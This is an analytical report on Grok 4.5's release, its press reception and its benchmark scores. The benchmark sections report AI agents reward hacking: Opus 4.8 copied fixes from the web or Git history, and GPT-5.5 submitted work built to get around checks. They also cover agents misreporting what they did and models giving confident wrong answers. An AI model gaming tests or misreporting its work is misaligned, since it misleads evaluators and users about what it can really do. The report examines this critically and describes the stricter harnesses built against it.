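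SpaceXAI made the process asynchronous, meaning the model keeps learning from finished attempts while others are still running. As a result, a long attempt may begin under one version of the model and be scored after a newer version has replaced it. Developers often correct for this by comparing the probabilities the two versions give to each step. If the old version chose a command with a probability of 20% and the new one would choose it with a probability of 30%, that step gets a weight of 1.5. Developers usually cap the weights so that a few unusual steps don't dominate. SpaceXAI has not described its own correction.

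### A wider mix than Composer 2.5

Cursor chose a broader training mix for Grok 4.5 than for Composer 2.5, adding science and mathematics tasks, research papers and other knowledge work. SpaceXAI lists coding, science, engineering and mathematics in the mix. Cursor says the model can also do finance and legal work, and the practice environments for "broader knowledge work" presumably included some of both. The companies have not published the proportions.

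SpaceXAI says the reinforcement learning still centered on multi-step software engineering and other technical work. According to the model card, the skills needed to fix a fault in a codebase also help with research and office tasks. This is plausible up to a point, since an agent building a financial spreadsheet also has to open files, run calculations and notice when a total is wrong. But it also has to know some accounting, which it won't learn from fixing billing software.

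Grading is also harder outside coding. A program can recalculate a spreadsheet, but no simple test can show whether a contract memo identifies the clauses that matter. A grading model could use a lawyer's checklist to check, for instance, whether the memo gives the correct notice period. But the grading model can be wrong, and a model trained against it for long enough may learn to write memos that satisfy the checklist but miss a problem the lawyer did not think to include.

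## 8 and 9 July 2026: the announcement and its reception

Staff at SpaceX and Tesla had Grok 4.5 at least ten days before the public did. Musk announced this private beta on 28 June, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). He wrote on X that early evaluations put the model "close to, perhaps exceeding Opus" and that reinforcement learning was still improving it, although Truell had said on 16 June that the model had met its training goals. If reinforcement learning began at the end of May, as Musk had planned, it lasted at least a month. Musk also promised a new model every month for the rest of the year, each trained from scratch.

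The companies postponed the launch of Grok 4.5 earlier that week to make the model more efficient, according to an internal memo first reported by The Information. Constantin (2026) relayed the memo on the morning of 8 July in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*. A delay of a few days would have left little time for more training, so the work was probably on the software that runs the model.

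Musk announced Grok 4.5 overnight, before its launch on Wednesday, 8 July. OpenAI announced the same night that GPT-5.6 would come out on Thursday, one day after Grok 4.5, as Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported.

The announcement included apps that the model had built from a single prompt, such as a simulation of the solar system with adjustable speed. Such demonstrations are weak evidence because the company picks them and readers don't see the failures. But programmers could test the model themselves, since SpaceXAI offered free use in Grok Build and Cursor for a limited time, and Cursor doubled its users' allowance for the first week.

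### Why some reports give 9 July

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on Wednesday, 8 July 2026. The company dated its announcement 8 July and described the model as launching "today". Singh (2026) also gives Wednesday as the launch day in the Reuters report *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*.

The Thursday date began with articles published before the model's release. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), published at 6:41 a.m. New York time on Wednesday, reported that Musk had promised the model for Thursday, 9 July. The French technology site Clubic gave the same date about two hours later. Musk had apparently written "tomorrow" in his post late on Tuesday, meaning Wednesday, but anyone who read it on Wednesday morning could easily take it to mean Thursday.

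After the launch, The Next Web's *Musk’s SpaceXAI ships ‘Opus-class’ Grok 4.5 to undercut OpenAI and Anthropic* still gave Thursday as the date of a "wider public release", although it described the model as already live on all Cursor plans. SpaceXAI's announcement mentions no second release. The Next Web may have relied on the earlier articles, or confused Grok 4.5 with GPT-5.6, which went from limited to general release that Thursday.

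Other 9 July dates come from time zones and ordinary delays. 樊 (2026), in *SpaceX联手Cursor发布Grok 4.5*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, correctly gives the launch day as Wednesday. Its timestamp is 7:05 on Thursday morning, when it was still Wednesday evening in the United States. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, covered the release for Engadget on 9 July, and the Malaysian newspaper The Star reposted the Reuters report the same day.

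The timestamps also narrow down the time of release. At 8:32 a.m. New York time, Clubic was still expecting the model, and by 7:05 p.m. Yicai had reported its release.

### What "Opus-class" meant

At launch, Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". He didn't specify a version of Opus or a test. Anthropic had released several Opus models by then, so a model could fit the label and still lose to the newest one on most tasks.

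Musk was more precise in a line quoted by The Information, calling the model "roughly comparable to [Anthropic's] Opus 4.7, but much faster". Opus 4.8 had already replaced that version as Anthropic's best Opus. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter issue from 9 July, traces the comparison to an internal assessment. The claim is more modest than "perhaps exceeding Opus", unless Musk already had Opus 4.7 in mind in June.

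SpaceXAI's charts only partly support the claim in the accompanying text that Grok 4.5 "exceeds comparable leading models" at real engineering tasks. In the charts, Grok 4.5 scores higher than Opus 4.8 on two coding tests, DeepSWE 1.0 and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and lower on two others, DeepSWE 1.1 and SWE-Bench Pro.

Axios wrote that, according to the chart, Grok 4.5 outperformed Opus 4.8 on several key benchmarks, but did not mention the ones where it lost. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026), by the analyst firm Constellation Research, called the two models "on par". That is a defensible summary of the charts, which show two wins and two losses, but it is a stronger claim than Musk's own comparison with Opus 4.7, and the firm had not tested the model. Constantin's paraphrase of the staff memo, that Grok 4.5 would compete with Opus 4.8 "in some respects", fits the charts best.

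According to Axios, SpaceXAI said Grok 4.5 beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models on speed, price and performance, but not their largest and latest ones. Musk expected to overtake those soon.

### GPT-5.6 and a crowded week

In June, the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 because of national security concerns about misuse, and government reviewers assessed the model's cybersecurity abilities in the meantime. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the talks with officials as cooperative and said that OpenAI had changed many things as a result. He called the government's technical abilities impressive.

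SpaceXAI had planned to launch even earlier, so it probably did not choose its date to get in just ahead of OpenAI. The timing was still awkward, because one of SpaceXAI's main arguments was that its model used fewer tokens for the same work. A day later, Altman told CNBC that GPT-5.6 Sol was 54% more token-efficient on agentic coding tasks. He said every business was now thinking about what it spent on AI and what it got in return. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that makes documents, spreadsheets and presentations. SpaceXAI had advertised Grok 4.5 for the same jobs, with plugins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

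GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 both received early praise from people with a stake in them. Axios noted that many of the most enthusiastic reviews of GPT-5.6 came from OpenAI employees, and the beta testers Musk had named for Grok 4.5 worked at his own companies. OpenAI also had some outside testers, including Pietro Schirano, the chief executive of MagicPath AI, who had used GPT-5.6 for months and called it the best model he had ever used.

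Grok hardly came up in the argument over which model was best. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, compared GPT-5.6 to a Porsche for getting around town and Fable 5 to a warp drive for crossing the galaxy. Meta also released an updated model that week, and OpenAI released new voice models.

### The press: a bid for business customers

Reporters based most of the launch coverage on the announcement and Musk's posts, so it is better evidence of how SpaceXAI wanted to sell the model than of how well the model worked.

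Singh linked the launch to SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which was meant to strengthen SpaceX's position in the "lucrative" market for business AI tools. The report compared Grok 4.5's prices with those of Opus 4.8, which cost far more, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost half as much for input and the same for output. Axios made the same comparison and concluded that SpaceXAI was positioning Grok as a serious contender for business use, even though it trailed competitors' best models. Axios also quoted Musk's description of the model as "maximally truth-seeking".

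The Next Web reported that SpaceXAI had been pursuing Wall Street clients for its Grok chatbot. Cursor's launch materials listed legal and financial work among the model's uses. *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, a post on Cursor's user forum, extended the list to "anything else you do on a computer", although the model's training had strongly emphasized software engineering.

Martin Peers, writing in The Information, was amused that SpaceX's AI unit was producing anything useful to businesses. The headline credited "a little help from Cursor". Peers called SpaceX "late to the party" because models for coding and agentic work were not new. He made the same complaint about a tool for building telephone agents that SpaceX had released a week earlier. But he took the two products as a sign that SpaceXAI still wanted its own AI business, beyond renting out its data centers.

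Clubic's *xAi n'est pas mort* (2026) argued that the real issue was what Cursor would lose by no longer being neutral. Cursor still sold its rivals' models but now had more reason to steer users towards its own, as it did for a week by doubling the allowance for Grok 4.5. Programmers might welcome the extra use but trust Cursor's recommendations a little less.

### Critics: invented answers and missing documents

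The Decoder pointed out that the hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's tests had risen to 54%, from 25% for the previous Grok, although accuracy had also improved. The firm takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Handy AI repeated the figure but wrongly described it as a rate on "unanswerable questions"; the questions do have answers. The criticism is still fair, particularly for a model that its makers recommend for legal and financial work, where a confident wrong answer can be expensive.

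Handy AI's other main complaint was that SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5 without a model card, though xAI had published them for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. Some businesses cannot approve a model without one. The newsletter also pointed out that Grok 4 had consulted Musk's posts before answering questions about immigration and the Middle East, and that many developers still associated the name Grok with the "MechaHitler" episode of 2025, when Grok praised Hitler on X. These incidents explain why people wanted to see Grok 4.5's safety tests, though neither is evidence of how the new model behaves.

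The newsletter Handy AI went too far in dismissing the benchmark results. It concluded that the companies had "forfeited the benefit of the doubt" on every chart, partly because the training data included Cursor code, and it claimed that the model had memorized the answers to CursorBench. Cursor had called the effect unclear and left the CursorBench scores out of the launch. SpaceXAI had published the weaker DeepSWE 1.1 score next to the better one.

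The newsletter based its verdict on published figures and other people's trials. It also called the model's low token use a "structural argument" in its favor and the joint training with Cursor worthwhile.

### Developers who tried it

Addy Osmani, a software engineer who writes widely read guides for programmers, wrote *Notes on Grok 4.5* after using the model himself. He had been skeptical of earlier Grok launches, but he found Musk's "Opus-class" description "directionally fair" and called the model the first Grok close to the frontier. He agreed with a commenter that it was competitive at software engineering, but gave few details of his own coding tests. The only failure he described was on a series of scrambled Rubik's cube puzzles, where the model stumbled several times.

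The model's speed impressed Osmani most. In a comparison where several models built the same apps, Grok 4.5 produced about 110 tokens per second and cost the least per reply. An agent may call its model dozens of times in one job, so a faster model can change how a programmer works. Osmani noticed that he no longer switched to another window while waiting.

Much of his other evidence came from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where the launch thread ran to 1,454 comments. Several of the people he and Handy AI quoted had given the model real work:

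- The user paradox460 had it remove Tailwind, a toolkit for styling web pages, from a project on which Opus had been struggling. Grok "aced it", quickly and cheaply.
- The user jonathaneunice asked it to review a full set of tests, and it found a substantive bug that earlier approaches had missed.
- Matt Holt, who created the Caddy web server, built an iPhone app with it using Apple's own tools.
- The author Gene Kim got noticeably better output on an advanced engineering task, along with a few invented Python errors.

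These reports are useful, but they probably overstate the model's ability, because people often try a new model on a task that their usual one has failed. Suppose Opus can do 80 tasks out of 100 and Grok can do 70, including 10 of the 20 that Opus fails. Programmers who turn to Grok only when Opus fails will see those 10 successes but not the 20 tasks that Opus can do and Grok can't, so Grok will look like the better model.

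Other comments were more general. The user Tiberium praised the model for reasoning four times as efficiently as Opus at a low price, repeating SpaceXAI's published figures without adding a new test. redox99 placed it at the lower end of the same tier as Opus, alongside GLM-5.2. bashtoni called it "not the best at anything, and not the cheapest either". A model could fit that description and still be a good all-round model at a good price, which is roughly how Osmani saw Grok 4.5.

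The main reservation was a lack of trust. Osmani reported that commenters had raised concerns about harmful content from Grok and attention from regulators, and that some refused to use the model because of who owned it. A better model would not resolve the objection to its owner, but SpaceXAI could partly address the other concerns with evidence, and Osmani urged it to publish its safeguards. Until then, he recommended Grok 4.5 for fast, cost-sensitive work where mistakes would not matter much.

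A later reaction came from GitHub (2026), which had been able to use Grok 4.5 for longer and added it to its Copilot coding assistant on 28 July. GitHub reported strong results on terminal-based coding in its internal tests and highlighted the model's tendency to run several tools at once and act directly. It published no scores, and it had an interest in promoting a model it was about to offer.

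Tesla's engineers were less enthusiastic. Days after Tesla imposed a $200-a-week cap on spending on other AI tools, Musk sent staff a memo asking them to switch to Grok as soon as possible, citing Grok 4.5's lower cost per token. *Elon Musk a demandé à ses employés de passer à Grok*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reported that the engineers preferred Claude for their daily work. Some of that may have been habit, but they preferred Claude even though Grok 4.5 was cheaper and Tesla had been one of the first two companies to get it.

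## The benchmark results the companies published

SpaceXAI and Cursor published their test results in three stages. The launch charts of 8 July covered a few coding tests. SpaceXAI added many more scores in the model card on 14 July and revised the card on 20 July. The launch charts left out Opus 4.7, although Musk had called Grok 4.5 "roughly comparable" to it. The first card included an Opus 4.7 score for one coding test and the revised card included four, so readers could not properly check Musk's comparison using the companies' own documents until twelve days after the launch.

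### What the tests require

In most of the tests, an agent gets a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its change history, and has to change the code. The startup Datacurve built DeepSWE from 113 such tasks in 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never sent the solutions to the projects, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each task has its own checking program, which passes any solution that behaves correctly.

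DeepSWE's tasks are large. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the average reference solution adds 668 lines across seven files. In one task, the agent had to make the same addition to two versions of an engine, and Opus 4.7 made it correctly in the first but left it out of the second.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) builds its tasks from changes that programmers have already made. The agent gets a project as it was before a change, with a description of the problem, and writes its own solution. The new code has to pass tests that the old code failed, without breaking anything that worked before. The public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks. Across the whole benchmark, the reference solutions average about 107 lines in four files, far smaller than those in DeepSWE.

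SWE-Bench Pro's grading has a poor reputation. VentureBeat reports an audit in which Datacurve found that the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. One agent solved a problem without a separate helper function and failed because the tests required that function by name. Datacurve sampled only 30 tasks, used a language model as the judge and had a competing benchmark to promote, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the helper-function failure is a real flaw that could affect any model.

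Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), which used the previous version, gives compiling code, training a model and configuring a system as examples. Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off virtual computer, and tests check whether the agent completed it.

Two other benchmarks measure much longer work. SWE-Marathon has 20 tasks, such as rewriting the server-management software Kubernetes in another programming language or building a working copy of the chat program Slack. The paper *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task. The agent gets two to ten hours and passes only if its work clears every layer of checks. For some tasks, these include a second agent that clicks through the finished program.

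FrontierSWE has 17 tasks, according to Desai and colleagues. It gives agents up to 20 hours per task and awards partial credit. Its main score is "dominance", which SpaceXAI defines as a model's win rate against a random baseline across the tasks, so a score of 78% does not mean the model solved 78% of them.

APEX-SWE, from the company Mercor, tests engineering work beyond writing code. Half of its 200 tasks require the agent to connect several services. In one, it had to fetch new contacts from a customer database, email each of them a welcome message and record the time. GPT-5.2 Codex, an older OpenAI model, passed six of the eight tests but failed the task because it sent seven emails, which was the wrong number, and the wording did not match the template. The other half require the agent to find the cause of a failure from 10 to 20 relevant lines among 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system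 logs. In *APEX-SWE*, Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) ran every model three times in the same harness, with a limit of one hour per task.

### The scores

The figures below come from SpaceXAI's revised card. All except the FrontierSWE figures are the percentages of tasks each model solved on a single attempt.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
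| DeepSWE 1.0 | 62.0 | 40.1 | 55.8 | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 53.0 | – | 59.0 | 67.0 | 70.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7 | 64.3 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 80.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| SWE-Marathon | 29.0 | 16.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| FrontierSWE (dominance) | 78 | – | 73 | 70 | 89 |
| APEX-SWE | 51.2 | – | 47.3 | 40.8 | 54.8 |

Grok 4.5 ran at high effort, GPT-5.5 at xhigh and the Claude models at max, except that Opus 4.8 ran at high on APEX-SWE. Fable 5 ran with a fallback model for requests its filters blocked.

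Fable 5 leads on every row but one. Grok 4.5 beats Opus 4.8 on five of the seven rows and GPT-5.5 on four, a strong result for a model that costs much less. The Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro comparisons are less reliable than the others because they mix different harnesses and possibly different rules. For Terminal-Bench, SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.5 in Grok Build and took the other scores from rivals' own documents or from leaderboards. For SWE-Bench Pro, Cursor notes that the rivals' scores are the ones their makers reported.

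DeepSWE 1.1 and APEX-SWE are better evidence because an outside company ran all the models on each test. Grok 4.5 ranks last of the four models scored on DeepSWE 1.1 and second on APEX-SWE. The tests measure different work, so both results could be right. Grok 4.5 may be better at connecting services and tracing failures than at writing large features.

Grok 4.5 also more than doubled Grok 4's average score on APEX-SWE. Kottamasu and colleagues had found that Grok 4 solved 36.3% of the tasks on connecting services and 5.7% of those on failures, an average of 21%. In a quarter of its failed attempts at connecting services, Grok 4 wrote tool requests that the software could not read. Training on the many records of working agents that Cursor supplied is a natural way to correct that mistake.

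SWE-Marathon is the only benchmark in the table where Grok 4.5 comes first. SpaceXAI emphasizes the result in its card, calling the model "exceptionally capable" at long engineering tasks, but the lead is small. Desai and colleagues ran each of the 20 tasks five times. If the scores in the card also come from 100 attempts, Grok 4.5 succeeded 29 times, Opus 4.8 26 times and Fable 5 24 times. The standard error of Grok 4.5's score would then be √(0.29 × 0.71 / 100), or about 4.5 points, so a rerun could easily put Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 ahead. Desai and colleagues also warn that one or two runs cannot separate models with close scores.

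The lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-Marathon is too large to dismiss that way, but it may partly reflect GPT-5.5's tendency to take shortcuts. In Desai and colleagues' own runs, GPT-5.5 submitted work designed to get around the checks in 26% of attempts. The checks caught all of these attempts, which scored zero. The rate for Opus 4.7 was only 0.5%.

### The comparison with Opus 4.7

Grok 4.5 scored 64.7% on SWE-Bench Pro and Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%, so "roughly comparable" is an accurate description of the result. If both figures cover the 731 public tasks, the difference is about three tasks.

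On DeepSWE 1.0, however, Grok 4.5 leads 62.0% to 40.1%, a difference of about 25 of the 113 tasks. It also leads by 13 points on SWE-Marathon and 4.4 points on Terminal-Bench. The Terminal-Bench figure for Opus 4.7 is a little suspect because it is identical to the one for Opus 4.8. That could be a coincidence, but the same document contains at least one obvious copying error, in its search scores.

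Taken at face value, the results suggest that Musk undersold his model, but mainly because of the DeepSWE gap, which depends on an unusually low score for Opus 4.7. When Datacurve released DeepSWE in May, it ran Opus 4.7 itself and got 54%. The 40.1% in SpaceXAI's card comes from a later run by Artificial Analysis with a different harness.

### DeepSWE's two versions

Grok 4.5 scored 62.0% on DeepSWE 1.0, about six points above Opus 4.8, and 53% on DeepSWE 1.1, six points below it. The labels on SpaceXAI's launch charts show that the two versions were run under different conditions. Artificial Analysis ran version 1.0 with each model in its maker's own harness, so Grok 4.5 presumably ran in Grok Build, Opus in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Datacurve ran version 1.1 with every model in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent.

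So the harness, the version and the tester all changed at once. Grok 4.5's two scores alone cannot show which change mattered, but Datacurve's results from May help, because they combine the old version with the common harness:

| Model | Version 1.0, maker's harness | Version 1.0, common harness | Version 1.1, common harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 66.1% | – | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 70% | 67% |
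| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | – | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | – | 59% |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.1% | 54% | – |

The two models with scores in both of the first two columns did better in the common harness, GPT-5.5 by almost six points and Opus 4.7 by 14. GPT-5.5 then lost three points when Datacurve moved to version 1.1, which is the only direct evidence of how the new version affected scores.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes version 1.1 as the same 113 tasks with updated environments and a new way of checking the work. Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, a set of notes for people who run the test, explains that under the new procedure the agent has to commit its work when it finishes, which means saving the changes to the project's version history. The grading software then copies the committed changes into a clean container and runs the tests there.

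This could catch an agent that does the work but finishes carelessly. Suppose an agent moves the `median` function to a new file but leaves that file out of its commit. The program works in the agent's own container, but the attempt fails because the clean container lacks the file. The same would happen if the program relied on extra software that the agent had installed along the way. If Grok 4.5 made such mistakes more often than its rivals, the new version would lower its score more than theirs. Neither company has published a breakdown of the model's failures.

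The harness is probably the larger cause. If version 1.1 lowered Grok 4.5's score by three points, as it did GPT-5.5's, the harness would account for the remaining six or so. In mini-SWE-agent, a model has to make all its edits through terminal commands, without the editing tools it would have in its maker's own software. VentureBeat notes that this could keep models from performing at their best. But it didn't lower the scores of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, at least compared with Artificial Analysis's runs. Grok 4.5 may depend more on its own tools, as Composer 2.5 seemed to when it beat its rivals inside Cursor's harness.

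Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* specifies three attempts per task and Datacurve's leaderboard uses four, for totals of 339 and 452. If every attempt is independent, the standard error of the difference between Grok 4.5's two scores is about 3.5 points, and the nine-point drop is more than two and a half times that. GPT-5.5's three-point drop could easily be chance, so the estimate of how much of the difference comes from the version and how much from the harness is rough.

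Programmers who use Grok 4.5 in Grok Build can reasonably expect the performance that produced the 62% score, while those who call the model through the API from a simple harness should expect something closer to 53%. The 53% score is fairer for comparing the model with its rivals, because all of them used the same tools.

The 22-point lead in the comparison with Opus 4.7 also disappears on the common harness, where Opus 4.7 scored 54% on version 1.0 and Grok 4.5 scored 53% on version 1.1. The comparison is inexact because the versions differ and the two runs may have used different effort settings. Musk's "roughly comparable" fits these scores much better than those in SpaceXAI's card.

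### Looking up the answer

SWE-Bench Pro's tasks come from real changes to public projects, so an agent with the right access can look up the solutions. DeepSWE largely avoids this weakness. SpaceXAI says in a footnote that it used controls against this kind of reward hacking when it tested Grok 4.5, and refers readers to an article by Cursor.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at max effort. A second model read the record of each attempt, without knowing whether it had passed, and judged whether the agent had worked out the solution or found it. In 57% of the attempts, Opus 4.8 had found the finished fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had searched the repository's Git history, the record of changes to the code, which still contained the later commit with the fix. Of the attempts that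 passed, 63% relied on a solution the agent had retrieved.

Cursor responded with a stricter harness. Before the agent starts, the harness replaces the Git history with a single commit of the unfixed code. It restores the original history only for grading. It also blocks internet access, except to a list of sites for installing ordinary software packages. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar approach, which hides the history and blocks access to GitHub, and cautions that these fixes may be incomplete.

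Under the stricter rules, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Jain concludes that newer models are much more likely to look for the answer, although the GPT models showed smaller drops. He also admits that the size of the effect depends on the prompt, since telling a model to keep working without stopping, for example, made it try to cheat more often.

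SpaceXAI's card compares Grok 4.5 with scores that rival companies published for their own models, possibly under looser rules. For Opus 4.8, this comparison still seems to favor Grok 4.5, because Anthropic's published 69.2% is lower than the 73.0% that Cursor measured under its strict rules. If Grok 4.5's 64.7% comes from that same strict harness, it trails Opus 4.8 by about eight points, not the 4.5 points in SpaceXAI's card. On the same assumption, it beats Composer 2.5, Cursor's previous model, by almost 11 points.

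The Opus 4.7 figure may be too high. Datacurve's audit found that about 18% of that model's passes on SWE-Bench Pro relied on a fix from the Git history. Removing 18% of the passes behind its 64.3% would leave about 53%. That is a worst case, because Opus 4.7 could have solved some of those tasks without the fix, and Anthropic may have blocked access to the history in its own test. Still, a 0.4-point gap between two scores from different testers is very weak evidence of which model is better.

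### SWE-Bench Multilingual and Composer 2.5

SWE-Bench Multilingual works in a similar way. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper on another model, describes it as having 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Grok 4.5 scored 78.0%, GPT-5.5 77.8% and Opus 4.8 84.4%. Cursor had reported 79.8% in May for Composer 2.5, its smaller and cheaper model, which apparently did slightly better than Grok 4.5, though the launch chart did not highlight this.

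The difference is about five tasks, and it may come from models looking up answers. Cursor ran GPT-5.5 itself, and the 77.8% it published matches that model's score in Jain's standard harness, which lacks the strict one's controls. Grok 4.5 probably ran under the same conditions. If so, it was about level with Composer 2.5, for which Jain measured 79.15% in that harness. Composer 2.5 scored only 71.6% in the strict harness, and nobody has published how far Grok 4.5's score would drop there. If Grok 4.5 ran under the strict rules instead, it beat Composer 2.5 by more than six points.

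Jain's results also include Opus 4.7, which neither company compared with Grok 4.5 on this test. At max effort, Opus 4.7 scored 84.8% in the standard harness and 80.5% in the strict one, both above Grok 4.5's 78.0%. Musk's comparison is a good rough summary of all these tests. Grok 4.5 was well ahead of Opus 4.7 on very long tasks, about level with it on SWE-Bench Pro and on DeepSWE in the common harness, and somewhat behind on repairs in many languages.

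### Why Cursor left out CursorBench

Cursor left CursorBench out of the Grok 4.5 launch announcement, although it had used the benchmark to promote Composer 2.5 two months earlier. It explained in a footnote that it did so because Grok 4.5's training data included a snapshot of Cursor's own code.

Jain prefers benchmarks like CursorBench because they draw on private code, so an agent cannot find the solutions on the public web. Training on that code removes much of the protection. How much the training helps a model on the benchmark depends on when Cursor took the snapshot of its code, and Cursor has not published that date. If it took the snapshot after its engineers made a particular change, the training data may have included the finished solution. If it took the snapshot earlier, the data would have included the surrounding code but not the solution.

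Cursor seems to have decided late to leave out its CursorBench score. On 12 July, four days after the launch, a caption on Cursor's German-titled product page, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, still mentioned results for "SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench multilingual, and CursorBench". Cursor had therefore at least planned to show a CursorBench score, and may have posted one briefly. The caption contains no number, so it does not prove that a score was ever public.

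Cursor was right to leave the result out and to explain why. It could have published a flattering score for its own product, and outsiders would have had no way to discover the problem. The company also said it had removed the code from the data for future models and was working on a larger update to the benchmark.

A similar problem could affect other tests. Deng and colleagues chose public projects whose licenses should discourage companies from training on them. But a programmer who works on such a project in Cursor sends parts of its code to Cursor regardless of the license, and some of that code may be among the trillions of tokens used for Grok 4.5. DeepSWE is less exposed to this problem because Datacurve never added its solutions to the projects.

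### Legal work, engineering and SpaceXAI's own tests

SpaceXAI announced at launch that Grok 4.5 ranked first on the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. SpaceXAI didn't publish a score or a list of the models Grok 4.5 beat, so the size of its lead is unknown. Neither version of the model card includes the test. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that Grok 4.5 can do the legal work SpaceXAI and Cursor were advertising.

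The revised card has a new section on engineering. In 3DCodeBench, models write code that produces three-dimensional objects, and Grok 4.5 came first with 49.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 47.0% and Fable 5 at 43.7%. CAD-Bench tests how well models design parts with adjustable dimensions. Fable 5 scored 88.5%, Opus 4.8 88.2% and Grok 4.5 88.1%, effectively a tie. For EEBench, a test of circuit design, SpaceXAI published only a chart of each model's score against the tokens it used.

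Grok 4.5 also scored close to the best models on two other coding tests. In ProgramBench, a model gets a finished program without its source code and must write one that behaves the same way. Grok 4.5's versions passed 57.2% of the checks, against 57.1% for Opus 4.8 and 60.2% for GPT-5.5. No model fully reproduced more than 0.5% of the programs. On SWE-Atlas-QnA, in which models answer questions about how a codebase works, Grok 4.5 scored 84%, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and one point above Fable 5.

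Grok 4.5 had a much larger lead on SpaceXAI's FalseClaimBench, which compares what an agent reports having done with the actual state of the files and gives the percentage of reports that are entirely true. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, Opus 4.8 59% and GLM-5.2 38%. Accurate reports would be valuable to programmers, who often have to trust an agent's summary of a long job. But SpaceXAI designed and ran the test, has not published the tasks, and may have trained Grok 4.5 on similar ones, so someone else needs to confirm the result.

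### Changes between the two model cards

SpaceXAI revised the model card six days after publishing it. The new version carries a revision date but no list of changes. Some of the changes added information, such as the scores for FrontierSWE and the extra rows for Opus 4.7. Others altered results that readers may already have relied on:

| Entry | 14 July | 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, Fable 5 | 65.5% | 54.8% |
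| APEX-SWE, effort for Opus 4.8 | max | high |
| DeepSWE 1.1, the model that scored 44% | Grok 4.3 | GLM-5.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, Opus 4.8 | 59.8% | 59.0% |
| FalseClaimBench, GPT-5.5 | 65% | no entry |
| DeepSearchQA, Grok 4.5 | 85.3% | 38.4% |
| DeepSearchQA, Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 40.7% |

The APEX-SWE change matters most for Grok 4.5's standing. Fable 5 was more than 14 points ahead of Grok 4.5 in SpaceXAI's first card, but is less than four points ahead in the revision. Unlike the first card, the revised one lists Mercor as the source of the results, so 54.8% is probably the correct figure. The corrected effort setting weakens Grok 4.5's standing, because Grok 4.5 had appeared to beat Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, but Opus 4.8 had run at high effort.

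The first card mislabeled a score in the DeepSWE 1.1 row. It attributed the 44% to Grok 4.3, though SpaceXAI's launch charts had already attributed it to GLM-5.2. The error made Grok 4.5 appear only nine points better than its predecessor on this benchmark. The revised card corrected the name, and SpaceXAI has published no DeepSWE 1.1 score for Grok 4.3.

The revision almost certainly introduced a new error in the DeepSearchQA results. This test asks questions that take several web searches to answer. In the first card, GPT-5.5 scored 87.8%, Grok 4.5 85.3% and Opus 4.8 84.8%. The revised card omits GPT-5.5 and lists Grok 4.5 at 38.4% and Opus 4.8 at 40.7%, exactly their scores on RelBench, an unrelated test of making predictions from database tables. Both models are very unlikely to have matched their RelBench scores to a tenth of a point, so somebody probably copied the RelBench figures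 into the wrong place. The mistake puts Grok 4.5 just below Opus 4.8 instead of just above it, so it looks like carelessness rather than an attempt to improve the results. The figures from 14 July are the better guide to how well Grok 4.5 searches.

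## What independent testers found

Artificial Analysis published its first results for Grok 4.5 on launch day. *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put the model behind only Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the firm's Intelligence Index, and level with GPT-5.5 on its Coding Agent Index. Mercor, the company behind APEX-SWE, also tested the model on professional work.

### The Intelligence Index

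The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of ten scores. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the weights towards agentic work, so that office tasks, terminal tasks and customer service make up half the total.

| Test | What it measures | Weight | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office work | 20% | 1543 (Elo) |
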